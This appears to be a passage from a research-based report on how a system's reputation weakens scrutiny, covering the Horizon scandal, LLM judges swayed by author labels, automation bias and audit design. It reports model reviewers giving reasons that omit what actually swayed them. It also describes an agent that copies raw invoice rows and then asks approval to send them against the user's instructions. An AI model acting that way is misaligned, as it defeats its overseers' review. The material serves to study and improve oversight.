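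The judgment was more favourable to the current version of Horizon than to earlier ones. In its *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), the Post Office said that the judge had recognised this version as "relatively robust" but that the Post Office had lost on virtually every other point. The reliability of the 2019 version is no evidence that earlier versions were reliable when people went to prison over their figures.

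Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the benefits department separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support. Campaigners want those cases reviewed too. In 2024, after a television drama had made the scandal much better known, Parliament passed a law quashing the convictions of hundreds of subpostmasters.

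By 30 September 2026, the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people and settled 87% of claims. It has given people with wrongful convictions until July 2027 to apply. The public inquiry was still under way in June, when LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported that Fujitsu had not said how much it would contribute or when. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a public dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations. A police investigation continues.

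Assumed reliability explains the early part of this history better than earned praise does. The Post Office and the courts treated Horizon's figures as correct without first asking for a track record that justified doing so. Apparent success could then have strengthened the assumption, since each conviction looked like another case in which Horizon had been right. But the convictions were poor evidence of Horizon's reliability, because the courts had often reached them by presuming that it was reliable.

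Complacency doesn't adequately explain the later years, when the Post Office had independent investigators, press reports and hundreds of complaints. Fraser, quoted in Computer Weekly, described "a simple institutional obstinacy" that persisted whatever the evidence. The barrister Paul Marshall called it denial in *Denialism* (2020). Admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have called old convictions into question and exposed the Post Office to large claims, so it had a reason to defend the system even if nobody there admired it.

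### Choosing cases because they failed

People know about these four systems because they failed, so the cases cannot show how often praised systems get too little checking. Even if all four had been lavishly praised before failing, that would be weak evidence of a link between praise and failure. If 80% of widely used systems receive public praise whatever their quality, four randomly chosen failures would all involve praised systems about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

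*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis* also covers an Epic model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 for this model, and independent studies found 0.70 on average. Some of those studies had a significant risk of bias, but the gap is much smaller than for the first sepsis model. Someone who studied only the sepsis model could easily conclude that Epic's accuracy figures were always far too high.

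The four cases also overrepresent faults that outsiders could measure. Anyone could compare Google's estimates with the CDC's published figures, Michigan Medicine had its own patient records, and the subpostmasters' lawsuit forced the Post Office to produce evidence. A praised system that gives wrong answers where no such evidence exists will not appear in a collection like this one. Investigators also know how each case ended, and outcome bias can make an ordinary decision to check less look reckless.

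To find out how common the problem is, researchers would also need to study systems that did not fail. Suppose 100 agencies cut their checking after winning an award, and four of them later have a scandal. Researchers who studied only those four would see that all of them had cut their checking, but not that 96 others had done the same without a scandal.

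## When the reviewer is itself a language model

A language model can read case files like those that went unread in Michigan at a much lower cost than an officer can, and organisations increasingly use one AI system to check another. The reputation of whoever produced the work may still affect a model reviewer's verdicts, even though the model does not get bored or hope for promotion.

### Why models review other systems' work

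Developers can check some outputs mechanically, by running tests on code or comparing an answer with a known correct one. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) explains that model judges became common where these methods work poorly, as with open-ended text or code without complete tests. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that on many tasks, model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.

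A language model that agrees with people's preferences may still be poor at finding faults. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that language models used as judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If a reviewer with rates of exactly 96% and 25% checked 1,000 decisions, of which 100 were wrong, it would give the right verdict on 889, fewer than the 900 it would get right by approving everything. It would also pass 75 of the 100 errors.

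A model reviewer can therefore miss most faults even when reputation doesn't influence it. But performance varies greatly with the task. Anthropic's classifier, for example, blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers refused.

### How a reputation reaches the model

Training is one way that names can come to affect a model's verdicts. A model trained on large amounts of text about Harvard or Elon Musk may produce different verdicts when either name appears in its prompt. Sometimes the model can work out the name itself. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini could identify who really wrote six out of ten scientific papers without internet access. The journal versions came out after its training data ended, but earlier drafts and news coverage had already circulated. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts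 until the model could no longer identify the authors.

The other route is the prompt, which may include a label or an endorsement along with the work. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a bias in which a judge rates the same text differently when the text is described as polished by experts. Such a label can affect a verdict even if the model has no information about the particular author.

### Endorsements, authors and firms

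Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, tested how endorsements affect a model's choices. They asked the model to act as an investor and choose which of two start-up plans was more likely to succeed, and added a sentence saying that a plan was backed by Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel or Saeid Kazemi, one of the researchers. Over 20 runs for each name, the famous endorsements shifted the model's choices by about 13 percentage points compared with Kazemi's.

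Camuffo and colleagues call this a halo effect, but part of the shift may be reasonable, because a rich backer can help a start-up succeed. Some changes in wording also had larger effects. Rearranging the question without changing its meaning shifted the results by 8 to 28 points compared with other versions. All 20 runs used the same pair of plans, so they show how consistently the model treated that pair, but not whether other plans would give the same result.

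Howell and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as both editor and reviewer in peer review. They gave it ten papers from a leading journal, combining each with 40 invented author names and four real universities, and also submitted the papers without author details. They collected 402,500 responses in total. As a reviewer, the model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when it had the author's identity, a reduction of about a quarter of the average rate.

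Prestige alone does not explain this, because half of the identified authors came from low-prestige universities. Papers from those universities received lower quality scores in every field, but most of the effects of prestige on rejection were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The result for anonymous papers also depends on only 500 responses. If these were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.4 points, which is larger than the effect, although adjusting for differences between papers would narrow it. All ten papers had already passed peer review at the journal, so fewer rejections might mean better judgement rather than excessive leniency. The audit included no deliberately flawed papers, so nobody can tell whether a name made the model miss errors.

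Prestige can also count against someone. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models invented legal cases. When the defendant in a discrimination case was a prestigious company, the models set compensation at about 1.6 to 3 times what they set for an ordinary one. They may have treated prestige as a sign that the company could afford more. Changing an expert witness's university from Ohio State to Yale reduced the rated likelihood of a death sentence by only 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points in earlier research on people. The smaller effects could easily be chance, because each condition had only about ten usable answers and results differed widely between runs.

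### When reputation changes how many faults a model finds

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, measured something closer to scrutiny. They asked eight models whether pieces of code contained a security fault. Changing nothing else, they described the code's author as either a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's well-known security research team, or a newly hired junior developer. The test set contained 435 faulty pieces of C or C++ code and 435 sound counterparts.

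The share of faults that the five open-weight models caught was 12.6 to 23.5 percentage points lower when the prompt named the security engineer as the author, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Mistral Small 3, for example, missed about 102 more faults under that label and raised 109 fewer false alarms. In signal detection theory, this is a change in criterion (how readily the models flagged code) rather than sensitivity (how well they told faulty code from sound code). Half the code in the set was faulty, and across the models only 49% to 55% of the code they flagged was faulty, so their verdicts were not much better than guesses under either label.

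A stricter criterion might be sensible if expert engineers write safer code. But Shahriar and colleagues also compared a long-standing contributor known for making software efficient with a newcomer whose earlier work had been rejected as inefficient. Neither description mentioned security, yet the average difference in faults caught by the open models was 24 points, compared with 18 for the descriptions that did. This looks more like a halo effect, although good programmers may tend to write code that is both fast and secure.

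For the security descriptions, the gap came mostly from the models catching fewer faults with the expert label than with no label. For the efficiency descriptions, more of the gap came from the models catching additional faults in the newcomer's code.

Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.2 caught 4.4 points more faults in code attributed to the security engineer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 3.8 points fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no overall difference, but its verdict still changed on 27 of the 435 faulty pieces, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. Some of these changes could be random variation between runs.

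### When the label names an AI system

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reputations of AI systems affect how language models judge their writing. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote ten blog posts, then judged all 30 with correct author labels, false ones or none. Posts labelled "Claude" generally did better, and posts labelled "Gemini" did worse. Claude chose its own posts as best 60% of the time when they carried its name, but about 18% of the time when they carried Gemini's.

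Reputation may not explain all of this, because some of the work was attributed to the model judging it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ideas without using model names. The sets were labelled either as the judge's "own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. The name "Claude" may therefore affect Claude's ratings partly because the model favours work labelled as its own.

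Saraf et al. and Camuffo et al. both made models choose between options, which can reveal preferences that would not affect an ordinary review. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models act as professors receiving requests for papers and data. Models that received one request at a time approved every one, whichever country it came from. They showed preferences between countries only when they could help just one of two people. A benefits agency's reviewer usually judges one decision at a time, so a preference like this might not change its verdicts.

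### Reasons that leave out the label

Model reviewers usually give a reason for their verdict, and an auditor might hope that it would mention any influence of reputation. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. Six models, most of them now several generations old, chose between two answers to a factual question or between two short stories. The researchers attached an invented label to each text, then swapped the labels and asked again. For example, if a model picked the first story 70 times out of 100 with the original labels and 25 times with the labels swapped, the labels would have shifted its choices by 45 percentage points.

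When models chose between stories, labelling the texts as written by a human or an AI shifted their choices by 7 to 45 points towards the supposedly human text, depending on the model. The labels appeared in no more than 2% of the reasons the models gave. On factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 18 points when one answer was attributed to an expert and the other to an unknown source, but these attributions never appeared in its reasons.

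Other labels produced a wider range of results:

| Label | Model and texts | Shift in choices | Reasons that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or old text | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3, stories | 74 points | 13% |
| New or old text | Qwen3, factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3, factual answers | 3 points | 46% |
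| Male or female author | GPT-4o, factual answers | 2 points | 0% |

The models' stated reasons did not reliably show what influenced their choices. Claude 3 Haiku's reasons never included a label that greatly changed its choices, while Qwen3's often included the author's ethnicity, even though that label hardly changed its choices.

A model's reason can omit the label partly because the prompt asked for the choice first, so the model wrote a reason for a choice it had already made. For factual questions, the prompt also told the model to consider correctness and clarity, so a reason that mentions only those qualities follows the instructions, whatever affected the choice. Asking for the reasoning first may not solve the problem, because Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models reasoned step by step but still justified biased answers or followed hints without mentioning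 them.

An auditor would learn little from the reasons Google's Gemma 3 gave for its choices between stories. Those choices shifted by 45 points depending on whether a story was labelled human or AI, but only 1.5% of the reasons mentioned the label. Suppose the label decided 45 of every 100 choices, including all those where the reason mentioned it. When a reason does not mention the label, the chance that the label decided the choice is then 43.5 out of 98.5, or 44%, compared with 45% for all choices.

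Asking a language model how much it trusts a source is not a reliable way to tell whether it will rely on that source. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to choose the algorithm's predictions even when the experts had performed better.

### How far the comparison with people goes

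These results resemble the human halo effect, including the failure of Nisbett and Wilson's students to recognise what had influenced them, but they may have a different cause. A model may reproduce associations between prestige and quality in its training text, or treat a label as a clue to the answer its user expects. Howell and colleagues found that an OpenAI model wrote very different CVs for the same invented authors depending on their university, which suggests that it had learned such associations. They did not show these associations caused its review scores.

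People and models can also respond differently to the same labels. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of online comments on a five-point scale. People gave badly reasoned comments an average of 3.35 when they were labeled as human-written and 2.53 when they were labeled as AI-written. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. The study tested human and AI authorship rather than fame, so it does not contradict the results on prestige. It shows that a label that misleads people may have little effect on a model.

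Making work look more thorough can make a model reviewer more likely to reject it, the opposite of what a halo effect would predict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by models checking whether work complied with rules. Elaborate records of how someone had done the work made some models reject more correct work, but did not make the models miss more errors.

### Testing praise for an automated system

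No published experiment appears to have praised an automated analytics system and then counted how many of its faults a model reviewer missed. Shahriar and colleagues counted missed faults but praised human programmers. Saraf and colleagues named AI systems but measured preferences and ratings of blog posts.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines the closely related question of whether models that audit code rely too much on assurances from a static-analysis tool, which looks for faults without running the program. However, a tool's assurance that particular code is safe differs from public praise for the tool. *Beyond fabrication* raises the question of whether a model judges an AI agent's honesty differently when the same company made both, which earlier research had not tested.

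We also don't know whether a model looks for less evidence when the system it reviews has a good reputation. Shahriar and colleagues put the code in the prompt, and in *Beyond Accuracy* the evidence of any error was always visible. A reviewer at the benefits agency might instead have to decide whether to open a bank statement or check an employer's records. If praise made it open fewer documents, experiments that supply all the evidence would miss the effect.

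The effect of a run of success on a language model reviewer would need a separate test. Howell and colleagues could submit the same paper thousands of times because GPT-4o-mini kept no memory of earlier reviews. A reviewer without memory cannot become complacent over months, as an officer might, unless someone includes the system's record in the prompt or the model reviews many cases in one long session.

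Researchers could test the effect of praise directly by giving a model 400 wrong and 400 correct decisions from the agency's fraud system, along with the case files. The model would review each case twice, once with a neutral description of the system and once with a sentence about its award. Researchers would then compare how many wrong decisions it caught, how many false alarms it raised and how many documents it opened. If the model caught fewer wrong decisions and raised fewer false alarms after reading about the award, it would probably be applying a stricter standard for reporting errors. If it caught fewer wrong decisions and opened fewer documents but raised at least as many false alarms, praise would probably have reduced its scrutiny.

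## What keeps scrutiny up while a system is doing well

An organisation that wants its reviewers to keep checking a successful system can train them, warn them, test them, change what they see, or decide for them which cases to check. The right choice depends on whether reviewers are checking less because they trust the system or because of their workload. Most of the evidence comes from experiments lasting minutes or hours, and little comes from offices where a system has worked well for years.

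### Letting people see the system fail

Failure training exposes people to a system's errors before they have to rely on it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this training with 24 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and suggested a diagnosis, and the students could check both against the system's readings. The researchers warned all of them that the aid might fail. For half of them, it did fail during training, raising no alarm for two of the ten faults.

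In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. This second group had also looked at the readings more often when nothing seemed wrong, about 19 times a minute rather than 14.

However, the training did not improve how students handled diagnoses. Both groups checked only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory had the opposite result. Trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but did not watch the readings more closely when the aid was silent.

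People therefore seem to learn which function can fail rather than to doubt the whole system. If the benefits agency trained its officers only on payments the system had wrongly held, they might check held payments carefully but still sign released ones without reading them.

People can learn the same lesson from a failure during real work. When the aid missed a second fault, 22.2% of the students without failure training overlooked it, about the same as the 18.2% of those who had the training. The main advantage of training is that the first failure harms nobody. Each group had only about ten people, so these percentages are uncertain.

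A larger experiment also found that an early failure helped. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students use a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of the 44 students who had seen this early failure followed another wrong diagnosis at the end (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%). The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure, five or 20, made no significant difference, but so few students followed the wrong diagnosis that a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

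Looking at more information does not always make a check more effective. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it, but four of those five seemed to have taken in little of what they saw.

Failure training can also make people trust a system less than it deserves. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust fell sharply after the early failure and never reached the level found in students who had not seen one, even though the aid then gave 20 correct diagnoses in a row. The extra checking did not take significantly longer. An office would still need to find out whether its officers had started rejecting correct decisions.

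### Warnings and accountability

Warning people about errors is much easier than letting them experience some. After their experiment on the wording of accuracy figures, Vicente and Matute tested a general warning that AI systems can make biased or wrong recommendations. In this second experiment, 198 people classified tissue samples with an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. People who had read the warning misclassified about 17% of those samples, compared with about 30% for people who had not. When the researchers switched the AI off, the warned group still misclassified fewer samples of that type, about 14% compared with 28%.

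A third experiment, with 243 people, produced a weaker result. It repeated the two conditions and added a group who worked without the AI:

| Group | Errors on the affected samples, first phase | Errors after the AI was off for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI | 4% | 6% |

While the AI was on, the warning made no significant difference, and both groups made far more errors than people working alone. More than 80% of the people in each AI group said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, so it seems many followed it despite knowing it was fallible.

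Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people once the AI was off, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than the group that had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other in that phase. The two experiments suggest that a warning is worth giving because it takes almost no effort, but that an organisation shouldn't rely on it.

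Accountability gives people a reason to act on what they know. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The effect may depend on what people have to account for. An officer who has to explain every delayed payment has a reason to sign quickly, but she would have a reason to open the file if she had to explain what she checked.

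The results may also differ for experienced professionals. In a 1998 flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling airline pilots they would be accountable did not reduce their errors. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

Managers can also undermine accountability by giving less credit for checks that find nothing, as the audit seniors did with the fictional junior Sam. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output. The second is hard to apply to AI agents, because the person who approves an agent's action is often the one who wants the task finished.

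### Planting known faults

Planted faults can measure how many errors reviewers catch, and they also make faults more common, which should counteract the prevalence effect. Airports use a version called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener later sees a message saying that the weapon was not real.

The earlier signal detection example suggests how much planting faults could help. With 1% of 10,000 decisions wrong, the reviewer caught about 10 of the 100 faults. If the agency adds 1,000 planted faults, 10% of the decisions she sees are wrong. If she adjusts her cut-off to match, she catches about 46 of the 100 real faults, but her false alarms rise from about 5 to 177.

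At 20 euros a check, reading the planted cases would cost 20,000 euros. If each real fault caught saves 1,000 euros, the 36 extra faults caught would save 36,000 euros. The agency would therefore gain only if each of the 172 extra false alarms cost less than about 93 euros to resolve.

There is laboratory evidence that this kind of adjustment can happen. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of making people less reluctant to report rare targets, and most failed. But short retraining periods with common targets and feedback on people's answers helped them stay less reluctant after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

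It is harder to show that planted faults help people detect real ones at work. Airports do not learn about most of the weapons their screeners miss, and screeners could get better at spotting inserted pictures without getting better at finding real objects. Covert tests, in which someone carries a dummy weapon through security, come closer to measuring how well screeners find real weapons.

An office could test planted faults more easily because it can re-examine old files. It could give planted faults to a random half of its officers, then have experts recheck a random sample of the ordinary decisions each half signed. If the officers who received planted faults let fewer real errors through, the method would have worked.

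The planted faults should also vary. If they are all forged payslips, officers may look only for forged payslips. The agency must cancel the planted decisions before they affect a payment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed fault as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, different work or more training. If managers punish officers for missed faults instead, officers may spend their effort learning to recognise the planted cases.

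### Hiding the reputation and separating the scores

Reputation can't influence a reviewer who doesn't know which system produced the work. The best evidence for hiding the source comes from people judging other people's work. For *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Among reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior researcher's.

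The experiment shows that hiding names removes a large influence on reviewers, but not that it makes them more accurate, because nobody knew the right verdict. A famous author's name can be useful evidence about a paper if a reviewer has no time to check every calculation. To test this for analytics systems, researchers would need to remove the name and the award from the file and count how many known errors reviewers then find.

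Hiding a system's past results can also hide useful information. An officer who hasn't been told that the fraud system often misjudges self-employed claimants won't know to check their cases carefully. The agency could avoid this by having one person use the record to choose cases for review and another review them without seeing the system's name or overall accuracy. Reviewers may still recognise a system from the style of its reports, as GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote well-known papers.

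Reviewers can also score each quality independently, so that a high mark for accuracy does not raise the mark for fairness. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a version of this in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He used to mark each student's exam essays one after another, and noticed that a good first essay made him more generous with the next. He started marking everyone's first essay before anyone's second, without looking at the earlier marks, and found that his marks for the same student differed more. This is one teacher's experience of marking students, not an experiment or a study of software.

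Using a different person for each quality should work better, but only if their impressions are independent. In the earlier model of halo, one rater whose general impression had a weight of 0.7 produced a correlation of 0.25 between two unrelated qualities. With two raters, the correlation becomes

0.49 × *r* / 1.99

where *r* is the correlation between their impressions. If they have formed their impressions independently, *r* is zero and the false correlation disappears. If both have read about the same award and *r* is 0.8, the correlation is still about 0.20. The agency would then need to hide the reputation as well as separate the scores.

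Having a different reviewer score each quality takes more people, and each reviewer may miss problems that involve several qualities at once. For example, a fairness reviewer might see that the system holds more payments to one group, while a security reviewer sees that fraudsters have been imitating that group's applications. The reviewers would need to discuss their findings after recording their scores.

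### Random audits

A record that comes only from the cases people choose to check can keep looking good because they check fewer of them. Random audits avoid this if the system's reputation does not determine how many cases the auditors examine. If a share *e* of decisions is wrong, and an audit catches a share *d* of the faults in the decisions it covers, the chance that *n* audits find at least one fault is

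1 − (1 − *e* × *d*)ⁿ

With 1% of decisions wrong, 100 perfect audits find at least one fault 63% of the time. The numbers needed for a 95% chance are:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | If audits catch every fault | If audits catch 80% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

The formula does not include the total number of decisions, so an agency that makes 10,000 decisions a month needs almost the same sample as one that makes a million. This makes audits relatively cheap for large organisations. At 20 euros each, 373 audits would cost 7,460 euros. But finding a fault is easier than measuring how common faults are. If 299 audits that miss nothing turn up three faults, the true rate could still be well below or above 1%.

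A good reputation might lead the agency to cut its audits from 100 a month to ten. If 1% of decisions are wrong and an audit always detects a wrong decision, the same formula puts the chance of finding a fault in any month at about 10%, down from 63%. The agency would then have a 30% chance of going a whole year without finding one. A fixed minimum number of audits prevents this, and managers can still move any checks above that minimum to riskier systems.

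A computer should choose the cases for audit after the officers have signed them. If officers know in advance which decisions auditors will examine, they can take extra care with those, and the sample will no longer represent the rest.

Audits give evidence only about the types of fault they check for. If auditors look only for forged payslips, their chance *d* of catching a biased decision is zero, so they will not find one however many audits they do. Auditors can find some faults only by comparing many decisions. For example, the agency's system might hold payments to one group twice as often as equally risky payments to another, even if there is a defensible reason for each hold.

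Even when auditors know what to look for, sampling from all decisions can be an inefficient way to find a fault that affects a small group. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 1,000 of them about self-employed claimants, and gets 6% of those 1,000 wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors, auditors need a sample of 498 if they draw from all the decisions, but only 49 if they draw from those about self-employed claimants. The agency has to suspect that group first, so it should keep some audits that cover everyone.

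Random audits can also justify giving a system more freedom. In the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend relaxing approval requirements for AI agents that have proved reliable. This is reasonable if the evidence of reliability comes from independent audits. A long record of human approvals would be much weaker evidence, because Bengio and colleagues also report that people start approving actions without scrutiny once they get used to the prompts.

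### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some measures change the order or pace of a review so that people have to think about the case themselves. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of these, which they called cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 participants. One group made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their decision. Another had to wait for the recommendation, and a third saw it only if they asked. Other groups saw the recommendation with an explanation straight away.

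Cognitive forcing significantly reduced how often people followed wrong recommendations, compared with showing the answer and explanation immediately. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an organisation that chooses its software by user satisfaction might reject the safer design.

Later experiments on deciding before seeing a system's advice have had mixed results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo, Karlos Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge defendants accused of crimes. Wrong advice from a supposed AI harmed people's judgements more when they saw it before deciding than when they saw it afterwards. But in the trial with heart sounds, deciding first did not help physicians overall.

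One explanation is that deciding first only helps people who trust their own answer enough to keep it, and many of the physicians did not. An officer with clear evidence in a bank statement may stick to their own answer, while one who has to judge whether an irregular income looks suspicious may defer to the score.

Deciding first also takes away much of the time the system was meant to save, because an officer who has to assess every claim before seeing its score does nearly all the work she would do without the system. The agency could instead hide the score for a random 5% of cases. Officers would then have to assess 500 claims a month from scratch, but the system would not influence those judgements. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such judgements create a record for later analysis. Disagreements between officers and the system would not show which was right, but experts could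 re-examine those cases first.

### How often an AI agent should ask for confirmation

For AI agents, part of the problem is how often to interrupt the user. People stop reading an agent's requests if it asks about every step, but if it asks only at the end, one early mistake can spoil all the later work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Jieyu Zhou and colleagues treat this as a scheduling problem and place confirmations where they should minimise the total time spent checking, diagnosing and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, this cut task completion time by about 14% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

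A simpler model shows how the agent's reliability affects the answer. Suppose a confirmation takes *c* seconds and reveals any mistake since the last one, and the user then has to redo every step from the mistake onwards at *t* seconds a step. If a share *q* of steps go wrong and mistakes are rare, confirming every *m* steps costs about this much time per step:

*c*/*m* + *q* × *t* × (*m* + 1)/2

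Less frequent confirmation reduces the first term but increases the second, because more work has to be redone after a mistake. The total is smallest when

*m* = √(2*c* / (*q* × *t*))

If a confirmation takes 30 seconds, redoing a step takes 60 seconds, and 2% of steps go wrong, the agent should ask for confirmation roughly every seven steps. If only 0.5% go wrong, it should ask roughly every 14. An agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes should therefore ask only half as often.

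The model applies only to mistakes that people can undo. Deleting a database or paying a fraudster may be irreversible, so the agent may need to ask before every such action, even if it is rarely wrong. The model also assumes that people read each request carefully. Anthropic's testers mostly did not, and more frequent requests could make their reviews worse.

The contents of the request matter too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse it.

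The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
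| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points had a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the organised version.

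Better information made reviewing slower and more demanding, which could matter more over a working day than in a 20-minute session. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than most users encounter. If violations were rarer, people would probably miss a larger share of them because of the prevalence effect.

The researchers wrote accurate statements of each action's consequences for the study, but a real product would have to generate them automatically. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For the other 13, a reviewer would see no statement of the consequences and might take that to mean the action was safe.

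### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what the system produces.

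These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

The main objection is that awareness alone changes little. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that both experts and beginners show it. In the simulated spacecraft experiments, many students likewise relied too much on the aid even though the researchers had warned them all that it could be wrong.

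The objection is strongest against an organisation that gives its staff a short course on automation bias and does nothing else. It is weaker against Article 14 as a whole, which also requires that people can understand and override the system. A measure can also be worthwhile even if it leaves much of the problem unsolved. Even a warning reduced errors in one of the two experiments by Vicente and Matute, and failure training greatly reduced some kinds of error without preventing them all.

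Deciding whether an organisation has complied is harder. Vicente and Matute note that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. The benefits agency could show a regulator its training certificates, but these would be weak evidence that officers still find errors. The share of planted faults officers catch and the results of random audits would be much better evidence.
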